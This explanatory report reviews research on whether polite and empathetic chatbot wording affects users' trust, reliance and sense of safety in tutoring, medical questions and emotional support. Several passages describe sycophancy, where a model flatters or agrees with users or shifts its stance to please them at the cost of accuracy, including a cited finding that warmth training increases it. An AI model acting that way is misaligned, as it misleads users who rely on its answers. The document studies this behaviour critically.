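# Does polite and empathetic wording make people trust AI chatbots and feel safe using them in education, healthcare and mental wellness?

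## What polite and empathetic wording is, and why it might affect trust

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. Students use them as tutors, patients and parents ask them about symptoms, and people who feel low or anxious turn to them for support. In all three settings, the user may have to admit not knowing something or disclose something private, then decide whether to act on the reply.

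A chatbot's tone is partly a design decision. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic builds models to keep a "warm relationship" with users. Such wording might lead people to like a reply more, trust the chatbot more, or follow its advice more often. Each of these effects can occur without the others, and none of them makes the advice correct. Most of the terms for distinguishing these effects come from older research on how people deal with each other and with machines.

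### Politeness and "face"

The best-known theory of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In *Politeness* (1987), they studied Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and argued that the same principles shape polite speech in every society. Other scholars dispute how well the theory fits all cultures, but chatbot researchers have borrowed its terms.

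Brown and Levinson's politeness theory starts from "face", a term they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman for the self-image that a person presents to others and wants them to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots* (Bowman, Cooney and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbots for mental health support, describes them as self-worth and autonomy.

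Many ordinary actions threaten face, whatever the speaker intends. According to eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, a University of Southampton teaching page, criticism and disagreement threaten the listener's positive face, while orders, advice, reminders and warnings threaten negative face. A tutor who points out a mistake and tells the student to redo the work threatens both, as does a nurse who tells a patient that a habit is harmful and has to stop.

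Brown and Levinson describe a range of ways to handle such an act. The eLanguages page illustrates them with a person at a bus stop who has no money for the fare:

- ask baldly ("Give me some money!");
- use positive politeness, which appeals to friendship ("Be a pal");
- use negative politeness, which apologises and leaves room to refuse ("could I possibly borrow some money");
- go "off record" and drop a hint ("Oh no, I'm out of cash");
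- say nothing and walk home.

Each step down the list protects the listener's face more, but the last two steps make advice less useful because they leave information unclear or unsaid. A student may not notice a hint, and a tutor who keeps quiet about an error spares the student's feelings but teaches nothing. Dropping a correction to please the user, instead of politely softening it, is closer to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate.

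Particular words measurably affect how polite a sentence seems. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, took more than 10,000 requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and asked five people to rate the politeness of each one. Scores centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Among the Wikipedia requests, those expressing gratitude averaged 0.87. Those with "could you" or "would you" averaged 0.47, against 0.09 for "can you" or "will you". Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence averaged 0.49, but those with "please" at the start averaged −0.30, presumably because it tends to introduce a command ("Please do not remove warnings"). Adding a courteous word therefore does not always make a request seem more polite. The raters all lived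 in the United States, and they judged the politeness of messages between people, not whether they would trust the writer.

Language models may hedge their praise more than people do. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now well behind the best models) to give feedback on performances such as a talk or a concert. When the performance was good, both groups paid compliments, but people dropped most of their hedging while the models kept hedging. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners could take hedged praise for veiled criticism, though they did not test this. Evaluators still preferred the models' wording in 66% of comparisons. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their mix of politeness strategies, so it is unclear what the evaluators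 were responding to.

### Showing understanding and expressing feeling

Psychologists usually divide empathy into cognitive and affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* gives the example of seeing a stranger cry and inferring that they are sad, which doesn't require feeling sad or caring about them. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling, or responding to it with an appropriate feeling of one's own.

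The second definition is hard to apply to machines because a model can produce language that reads as caring while only predicting text (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), several language models did well on standard psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) instead defines affective empathy as the capacity to generate a response that fits the other person's state, which a system could in principle do without feeling anything. Readers therefore need to check which meaning a researcher intends.

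The effect of wording on users depends on the empathy that appears in the text. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, worked with clinical psychologists on a scheme for identifying it. They looked for three things in a reply to someone in distress. An emotional reaction expresses the writer's own feeling ("I feel really sad for you"). An interpretation states what the other person seems to be feeling ("This must be terrifying"). An exploration asks about something the person has not said ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). Emotional reactions are part of affective empathy, while interpretations and explorations are part of cognitive empathy. Each can be weak or strong. For example, "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation because it names no feeling. A reply that contains only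 advice or facts counts as having no empathy, even if it is useful.

Sharma and colleagues applied the scheme to messages between ordinary people on support forums. Trained annotators read 7,062 replies from one forum, TalkLife, and found a strong interpretation in 1,351 and a strong emotional reaction in only 461. A chatbot that says it feels sad in every reply is therefore doing something human supporters on TalkLife seldom did.

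Politeness limits the damage that a message might do to the listener's self-worth or freedom, while empathy addresses what the listener already feels. The two overlap in practice.

### One correction in three versions

Suppose a student has to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. The student writes n = 2k, gets n² = 4k², notes that this is even, and tells the chatbot that the attempt took a whole evening. The algebra is correct, but it proves the converse, that an even number has an even square. A sound proof can start from an odd n and show that n² is odd. The table gives this correction in three tones, with the words that serve a social purpose in italics.

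| Version | Wording | What the italic words do |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | This proof fails. It assumes that n is even, which is what it has to show, so it proves only the converse. Start again: assume that n is odd and show that n² is odd. | There are none. Both the criticism and the instruction are bald. |
| Polite | *Thank you for sharing this. I'm sorry to send you back to it, but* this proof fails. It assumes that n is even, which is what it has to show, so it proves only the converse. *Could you please* start again: assume that n is odd and show that n² is odd? | The thanks are positive politeness. The apology and "could you please" are negative politeness: they acknowledge the imposition and turn an order into a request. |
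| Empathetic | *You gave this a whole evening, and it must be disheartening to hear that* this proof fails. *I feel sad about that.* It assumes that n is even, which is what it has to show, so it proves only the converse. *Are you worried about falling behind?* Start again: assume that n is odd and show that n² is odd. | "Must be disheartening" is an interpretation and the question is an exploration, both cognitive. "I feel sad" is an emotional reaction, which is affective. |

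The polite version is a little stiff because keeping the mathematical content identical across versions rules out some of the most natural ways of being polite. A human tutor would probably have begun with a compliment or a "perhaps", but "your algebra is neat" adds information about the proof, and "there may be a problem" expresses less certainty than "this proof fails". An experimenter who allows such wording gets more realistic messages, but can no longer be sure whether users reacted to the courtesy or to the added praise and doubt. Length could also affect the results, because the blunt version has 35 words, the polite one 52 and the empathetic one 60, and a user might take a longer reply as a sign of effort.

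### Warmth, competence and the grounds of trust

Social psychologists have found it useful to describe first impressions, which can be wrong, along two dimensions. Warmth is the impression that a speaker is friendly and means well, and competence is the impression that the speaker is capable and knows the subject.

Ibrahim and colleagues take their definition of warmth from this tradition, specifically from the stereotype content model in psychology. They consider a language model warm to the degree that its output leads users to infer good intentions. They associate warmth with wording such as expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns like "we", an informal style and language that validates what the user feels or thinks. When warm wording validates what a user thinks, it can become agreement.

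Trust involves more than a good impression. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A parent who decides not to call a doctor because of a chatbot's advice is trusting it in this sense, but a student who asks it for a joke hardly is, because the student has nothing to lose.

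Mayer and colleagues propose that people judge whether someone is trustworthy by three qualities: ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (wanting to do them good) and integrity (holding to principles that the person judging accepts). Thanks and sympathy from a chatbot look like direct evidence of benevolence. They are not evidence of ability, but users might treat them as if they were, or might take repeated apologies and hedges as a sign that the chatbot is unsure of its facts. Empathetic wording could also reduce trust in a chatbot's integrity, because a user who is convinced that software has no feelings would consider "I feel sad about that" a false statement.

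*Understanding human-AI trust in education* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) cites an argument by McKnight and colleagues that two of the three grounds for trust, caring about others and having integrity, do not apply to technology because it has no will of its own. McKnight and colleagues replaced the three grounds with functionality, helpfulness and reliability, which suit tools such as spreadsheets well.

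Pitts and Motamedi surveyed 229 undergraduates to see which set suits a chatbot. The human-like set (ability, benevolence, integrity) better predicted students' willingness to depend on the chatbot, while the system-like set better predicted whether they found it useful and intended to keep using it. Students apparently judge chatbots in both ways. The survey shows which attitudes occur together, not whether changing a chatbot's wording would alter any of them. Its results are still a reason to include benevolence and integrity when explaining trust in chatbots, as qualities that users perceive whether or not the chatbot has them.

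### Trust, reliance and being right

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems, Lee and See stress this distinction because trust is not the only thing that affects what people do. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A student may distrust a chatbot but use its answer because nobody else is awake at midnight. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a trust questionnaire which advice people followed, or learn why they followed it from a record of their behaviour alone.

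People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so risked losing the benefits of automation. With a chatbot, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

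An invented example shows how these fit together. A chatbot gives each of three users 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| User | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wary | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Credulous | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 77 |
| Discerning | 76 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 94 |

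The credulous user makes slightly more good decisions than the wary one, but only because most of the advice is right. This user accepts 95% of right and wrong advice alike, so the quality of the advice doesn't affect whether they accept it. If the 20 wrong answers concern drug doses, the wary user is much better off. If friendlier wording turned wary users into credulous ones, a researcher who counted only acceptances would see a rise from 65 to 95 and might report a success.

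Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific. For example, a well-calibrated student might rely on a chatbot for algebra but check every historical quotation it gives. Calibration does not prevent every mistake, since someone who correctly believes that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, but cannot check its answers, will sometimes accept a wrong one. Courteous wording that is equally common in right and wrong answers does not help users calibrate their trust, because any trust it adds will apply to both.

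### Psychological safety with one person and a machine

Psychological safety is the belief that one can ask a question, admit a mistake or disclose something without being judged or punished. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson did much to popularise the term with her 1999 paper *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. In her work, it is a property of a team, whose members share the belief that the group is a safe place to take such risks.

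Safety in this sense is different from knowing what to expect. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict the boss's reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves.

When researchers apply the term to one person and a chatbot, there is no group to share the belief, so a measure designed for teams needs new questions. The risks also differ. Colleagues remember an embarrassing question and may repeat it, and a manager can hold it against someone at the next promotion. A chatbot has no such role in the user's life, but the company that runs it may keep the conversation, and a school or employer may be able to read it. Gentle wording can reassure users that they won't be scorned, but it doesn't affect who can read what they wrote.

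Feeling safe using a chatbot is also different from trusting its answers. Someone may feel comfortable asking a chatbot about an embarrassing symptom because no person is listening, but still not trust the reply.

### Why courtesy from a machine might help or hurt

One line of research predicts that polite and empathetic wording will raise trust. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers, even though they know they are machines. If this "computers are social actors" hypothesis holds, a courteous chatbot should gain much of the goodwill that a courteous person would.

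Early evidence supports this. Bowman and colleagues recount that users of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, told it intimate things, including some users who knew it was a program. They also describe an experiment by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard with Laura, an animated exercise adviser. Users felt a stronger working bond with a version that expressed empathy and made social conversation than with one that did not, and were more willing to continue with it. The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show that empathetic sentences alone caused the result.

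The opposite prediction is that care from a machine will seem false and lower trust. Participants in an interview study cited by Bowman and colleagues saw little need for a social relationship with conversational software and preferred it to focus on the task. Other work in their review found that users can perceive social talk from a computer as fake. The important variable is perceived authenticity, the impression that expressed care is sincere and fits the speaker. Experiments have since found that a chatbot's empathy can come across as inauthentic.

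Both predictions may be right, but for different people. Lee and See report findings by Nass and a colleague that dominant users tended to like a computer that told them "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". So even if people apply social rules to computers, they won't necessarily all prefer softer wording.

The predictions may also each be right about a different kind of wording. Polite phrases such as "Could you please" make no claim about the speaker's inner life. Cognitive empathy, as in "This must be disheartening", makes a claim about the user, which a machine could get right. Only affective empathy, as in "I feel sad", requires the speaker to have feelings. If falseness puts people off, affective empathy should put them off most, cognitive empathy less and plain politeness least. An experiment cannot detect this pattern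 if it compares a "neutral" chatbot with a "warm" one that mixes all three kinds of sentence.

Bowman and colleagues note that people often see computers as non-judgemental, which may make it easier to confide in them. If so, some of the psychological safety comes from not talking to a person, and a blunt chatbot would provide it too. A very human tone might even reduce that safety by reminding users of the people whose judgement they hoped to avoid.

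## How readers rate AI replies, and what changes when they know a machine wrote them

Researchers who study how empathetic chatbots seem usually show people a chatbot's answers alongside a clinician's and ask them to rate both, without saying who wrote which. These comparisons are the best-known evidence that chatbots come across as caring, but most measured empathy, not trust. Other experiments changed what readers believed about who wrote the reply, and one also asked how much they trusted it.

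### Blind comparisons with clinicians

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 answer 195 medical questions that verified physicians had already answered on Reddit's AskDocs forum. Healthcare professionals who didn't know the source of each answer preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), reports that they judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', and rated the information good or very good in 78.5% of the chatbot's answers, against 22.1% of the physicians'. It also reports that the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52.

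That difference in length may explain some of the result, because a short answer has little room for sympathy or explanation. A later study compared answers about breast reconstruction from surgeons and other clinicians with full and brief answers from ChatGPT. Medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as significantly more empathetic than the clinicians' answers. Its brief answers also scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

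*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 such comparisons, including both of these. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. The two exceptions were in dermatology.

The studies used different rating scales, so Howcroft and colleagues converted their results to standardized mean differences. A standardized mean difference is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If chatbot answers averaged 7 out of 10, clinicians' answers averaged 5, and the standard deviation was 2.3, the standardized mean difference would be 2 ÷ 2.3, or 0.87. Howcroft and colleagues got the same figure from the 13 studies they could pool, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to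 1.20. They estimate that ChatGPT would have a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison.

Results varied widely between studies, from −0.99, in favour of the dermatologists, to 2.08, in favour of a chatbot that replied to patients' complaints. Howcroft and colleagues estimated that 97% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance (I² = 97%). The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any particular clinic. All 13 studies used ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, which are now several generations old.

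How researchers measured empathy could also affect the results. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated methods, typically a single question. The other used the CARE scale, a ten-item questionnaire about empathy in consultations, scored from 10 to 50. In that study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated answers from ChatGPT and neurologists. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher, a standardized mean difference of only 0.15.

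Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found a larger difference, 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60. At least three of the four were already in the earlier pool, so this is not independent confirmation. Their review is more useful for showing that answers rated more empathetic are not always rated better in other ways. The multiple sclerosis patients, for example, were about equally satisfied with both sets of answers. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but evaluators found the physicians' answers more useful and preferred them more often (46.9%, against 34.9% for ChatGPT). None of the ten studies in the review measured trust directly, and none was a randomized trial.

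### A direct measure of trust

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, did ask about trust. They reused 65 of the AskDocs questions, with the original answers from physicians and ChatGPT. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 for empathy, quality, trust ("How much do you trust this response?"), liking and overall goodness.

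The experiment varied the actual author and the stated author separately. Some people read a chatbot's answer but were told a physician wrote it, some read a physician's answer but were told a chatbot wrote it, and the rest were told who actually wrote the answer. The table gives the average trust scores for the 1,454 people in the final analysis.

| Actual author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" | Effect of the label |
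|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.58 | 0.36 |
| Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 | 0.36 |
| Chatbot's lead | 0.82 | 0.82 | |

Readers trusted the chatbot's answers 0.82 points more than the physicians', averaged across labels. They trusted answers 0.36 points less when they thought a chatbot had written them, averaged across actual writers. Both differences were statistically significant. Labelling an answer as a chatbot's lowered trust by the same amount whether a chatbot or a physician had written it, so readers still trusted accurately labelled chatbot answers more than accurately labelled physician answers (3.58 against 3.12).

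The other four ratings followed broadly the same pattern, but the label affected trust the most. Averaged over the two kinds of answer, the label changed trust by 0.36 points, empathy by 0.30 and quality by about 0.19. Readers who believed a chatbot had written the answer apparently considered the information nearly as good but trusted it less.

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed an attention check, misremembered the stated author or could not summarise the question. In the final sample, 978 people had read the "physician" label and 476 the "chatbot" label. If the exclusions caused that imbalance, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

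To find out why the chatbot's answers did better, the researchers asked trained students to code the wording of both sets. The students, who did not know that a chatbot had written any of the answers, scored each element from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The last column of the table gives the standardized difference, which is positive where the chatbot's answers scored higher.

| Element | Chatbot | Physician | Difference |
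|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, shows active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validates emotion or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
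| Praises the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The chatbot's answers contained more validation and reassurance, but these were among the smaller differences. The largest difference was that the physicians seemed rushed. The chatbot also gave more medical information and organised it better. Any of these differences could make an answer seem more trustworthy, and some would be reasonable grounds for trusting it.

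Ruben and colleagues then looked for groups of elements that predicted readers' empathy ratings. They found two in the chatbot's answers. One combined validation, reassurance, praise and similar wording, and the other combined collaborative language with not seeming rushed. All the coded groups together explained 22% of the variation in empathy ratings for the chatbot's answers, against 62% for the physicians' answers. This analysis concerned empathy, so it does not show which elements made people trust an answer.

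One of the questions came from a 28-year-old who was "freaking out" after reading that people with an untreated narrowing of the aorta live to 35 on average. The physician and the chatbot both began by saying sorry. The physician then explained why an average could not predict one person's life, said the chances were probably good, and promised that the patient would not "drop dead suddenly". The chatbot described the condition and its treatment, said the outlook depended on many factors, and recommended a cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional. The physician's answer is blunter in places, but it addresses the patient's fear more directly. A reader who trusted one answer more might have been responding to its tone, caution or medical content.

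The physicians were also volunteers answering strangers on a public forum. Ruben and colleagues warn that these replies probably don't represent how doctors write to their own patients, so the 0.82-point lead should not be taken as a general gap between chatbots and doctors.

### The same kind of reply under a different label

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, asked 6,282 participants across nine studies about emotional situations in their own lives. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Participants found replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

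Dora Zhao (2025) describes the first of these studies in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. Whether the reply was labelled as AI or human made a standardized difference of 0.34 to their empathy ratings. Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47. That sample is too small for the higher figure to be good evidence that the effect has grown.

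Both experiments also averaged people's ratings of mutual warmth, of feeling energised together, and of mutual trust and respect. The human label raised this average by 0.43 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.37 in the replication, but the average does not show how much of the change was in trust.

The label's effect also depended on the kind of empathy in the reply. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to emphasise cognitive empathy (understanding someone's feelings), affective empathy (sharing them) or motivational empathy (concern for someone and a wish to help). People rated replies that mainly showed understanding almost the same under either label, but they rated replies that emphasised shared feeling or care higher if they thought a human had written them. This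 fits the prediction that affective empathy from a machine would put people off more than cognitive empathy.

A service that hides its use of AI may still get lower ratings. Participants who suspected that a supposedly human author had used AI also found the reply less empathic and supportive. Zhao's smaller study found no statistically significant effect of this kind. Ruben and colleagues consider it an ethical imperative to tell patients when a chatbot has helped write a reply, even though their results suggest that disclosure lowers ratings.

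Results differ on whether labelling a reply as AI-written outweighs the advantage of its wording. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the AI replies kept their advantage despite the label. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, describe an earlier experiment in which accurately labelled AI and human replies made people feel equally heard. In a study of therapy transcripts, reported in PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, readers rated the AI text higher until they knew who had written each text. They then rated the human text higher, even for factual correctness, which a label cannot change. The outcome presumably depends on how good the human writing is and how strongly readers react to the label.

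Labelling a reply as AI-written sometimes has little effect on how readers rate it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, advice labelled as AI-written scored slightly lower on average than advice labelled as human-written on every measure, but none of these differences met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Almost a third of the original participants did not correctly recall their instructions, so the label may have been easy to miss.

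In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. Advice with the AI label scored 3.60 out of 5 for quality and 3.08 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.91 and 3.41 for advice with the human label. The actual author affected quality ratings more than the label did, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and the human advice 3.46. These participants were judging advice for somebody else, which may be why the label affected them less than it did participants in the study by Rubin and colleagues, who had just described their own troubles.

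Labels can also affect what people say they would do. Festor and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had contributed to it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a US experiment in which participants reported less trust, and less intention to seek help, when a physician's profile mentioned AI-assisted diagnosis. The researchers found both effects without changing the tone of anything the patient would read.

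### Rating a reply highly and choosing its author

Most of these experiments assigned people an author, but outside an experiment people can often choose whether to turn to a human or an AI. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a deck and read a reply that actually came from that source.

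Later studies used better human replies and people's own experiences. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their lives, chose a source for each reply, and returned later to read replies to up to two of them. The last column gives the AI's lead in rating-scale points, for response quality in Study 1 and for empathy in the others.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead |
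|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders, and others whose replies had scored well | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants, about the person's own situation | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In every study, people chose human replies more often but gave the AI's replies higher ratings. They knew the true source each time, so mistaken beliefs about who wrote the replies cannot explain the results. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller against the selected human replies in Study 3, which suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on which humans the researchers recruit.

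The preference for humans was fairly mild. About a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. Participants rated only replies from sources they had chosen, so those who never picked the AI did not rate it. The AI's ratings might have been lower if everyone had read replies from both sources.

It is unclear why people choose replies that they rate lower. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and finds the same paradox elsewhere. One explanation, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that human empathy takes time and emotional energy, so receiving it is a sign that one matters to somebody. Wenger and colleagues' results only partly support this. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort scored higher for empathy, especially when a human had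 written them. But participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies, perhaps because they judged how much effort a human would have needed to write them.

Alternatively, people may want something other than a well-written message. Readers did not consistently find the AI's replies more authentic than good human ones, or feel more connected to their author. When Rubin and colleagues offered people an immediate AI reply or a slower human one, many waited for the human. According to the Harvard institute's account, some were willing to wait just for a human to read what they had written, even if that person never replied.

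Participants in these experiments always chose between an AI and a stranger. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from his best friend because of their relationship. Wenger points out that AI may be most valuable when no human is available, which their experiments did not test. People who choose a human for comfort may still trust a chatbot's information. For example, someone could want a friend's sympathy after a diagnosis but ask a chatbot what the diagnosis means.

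### From ratings to trust

Trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, involves being willing to make oneself vulnerable, but a participant who rates a reply 4 out of 5 for trust risks nothing. In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters had not asked the questions themselves, and some were clinicians or students. Patients deciding whether to take a drug might weigh the same words differently, and they might already know the clinician. Only two of the 15 studies involved clinicians who were replying to their own patients and had access to their records.

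Readers who see only a single reply also can't notice repetition. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, and sorted their wording into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing the problem. One fixed sequence of tactics matched between 83% and 90% of the AI replies, while the human replies were more varied. One such reply may seem thoughtful, but someone who reads the same pattern every evening might start to find it mechanical. Ratings could also change in longer conversations. In a study of inflammatory bowel disease that Richter and colleagues review, ChatGPT and specialists scored almost the same for empathy overall (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5), but ChatGPT did worse on excerpts from consultations with several turns.

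High ratings also do not show that an answer deserves trust. Richter and colleagues describe a German study in which 64 patients and a group of physicians rated answers to 100 medical questions. The physicians considered a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, though they said the same of more of the human experts' answers. The patients could not identify ChatGPT's potentially harmful answers and still rated them as useful. Han and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both how much trust people feel and how well they recognise wrong advice.

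These experiments also can't show how much trust comes from polite or empathetic wording. Comparing a chatbot with a physician changes the facts, length and structure of the answer along with its tone, while changing only the label doesn't change the tone at all. Rubin and colleagues came closest when they varied the kind of empathy in the reply, but they studied how the label affected emotional support, not whether people trusted advice. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would have to give the same advice from the same stated author in different tones and measure trust.

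## Experiments on tone in education

Several experiments in education come close to this design. Researchers wrote the same feedback in polite and direct versions, then compared what students thought of the tutor or how much they learned. Most experiments measured only one of these outcomes, so the evidence on trust and on learning comes largely from different ones.

### Polite feedback from a chatbot or a teacher

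In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks (2025) asked 284 university students to read a dialogue in which a student received either polite or direct feedback from either a chatbot or a human teacher. Each participant read one of the four combinations.

Participants rated the feedback giver's expertise, benevolence and integrity, which are nearly the same three qualities as in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. They also rated agency (roughly, how capable and assertive someone seems) and communion (close to warmth).

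Students rated the polite feedback giver higher on benevolence and communion, and the direct one higher on agency. In the main results, wording had no effect on ratings of expertise or integrity. Politeness therefore seems to have strengthened only one of the three grounds for trust, benevolence.

This makes sense if readers treat courtesy as evidence of good will but not of ability. A blunt "Start again" shows less concern but may make the tutor seem more confident. A questionnaire whose only question is "How much do you trust this tutor?" could miss both effects, because a gain in apparent good will might cancel out a loss in apparent confidence.

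The students also rated the chatbot as less benevolent than the human teacher, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers wanted to know whether politeness would narrow the gap in trustworthiness between chatbots and teachers. Polite feedback received higher benevolence ratings, but this does not show that the gap narrowed, because politeness could raise a teacher's ratings just as much as a chatbot's.

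Beliefs about the tutor may also affect how students write to it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had one session with a tutor they believed was human and another with a tutor they believed was an AI. The same human gave the feedback in both. Some students said they had written more casually to the "human" tutor and more directly to the "AI". Brummernhenrich and colleagues' participants only read a finished dialogue, so they couldn't adapt their writing in this way. Nobody criticised the participants' own work either, so the experiment may understate how much a blunt correction hurts. It also didn't test whether participants would follow the feedback.

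### Friendliness, compliments and agreement

*Charm-bots* (Molina, Lum et al., 2026), presented at the Learning Engineering Research Network's 2026 meeting, describes a planned study in which students would talk to the chatbot themselves. The researchers plan to assign 17 students to a friendly-toned version of ChatGPT and 17 to a neutral one. Each student will ask for help with chemistry concepts, which the researchers call objective questions, and for advice about vague medical symptoms such as a loss of appetite, which they call subjective ones. The paper has no results. The researchers expect the friendly version to increase students' trust and their intention to keep using the chatbot, and trust to be higher for objective questions.

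The results are still pending and may be inconclusive because the groups are small. With 17 students in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also want to learn whether students' trust is calibrated. The comparison between chemistry and symptoms can't fully show this, because a chatbot can be wrong about chemistry and right about symptoms. A test of calibration has to compare students' trust with the accuracy of the answers they received.

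The plan also treats a friendly tone and sycophantic language as the same thing. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested two parts of sycophancy separately in an experiment with 224 people. Their chatbot either paid compliments or stayed neutral, and either shifted its stance to suit the user or kept it consistent. Shifting its stance made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot.

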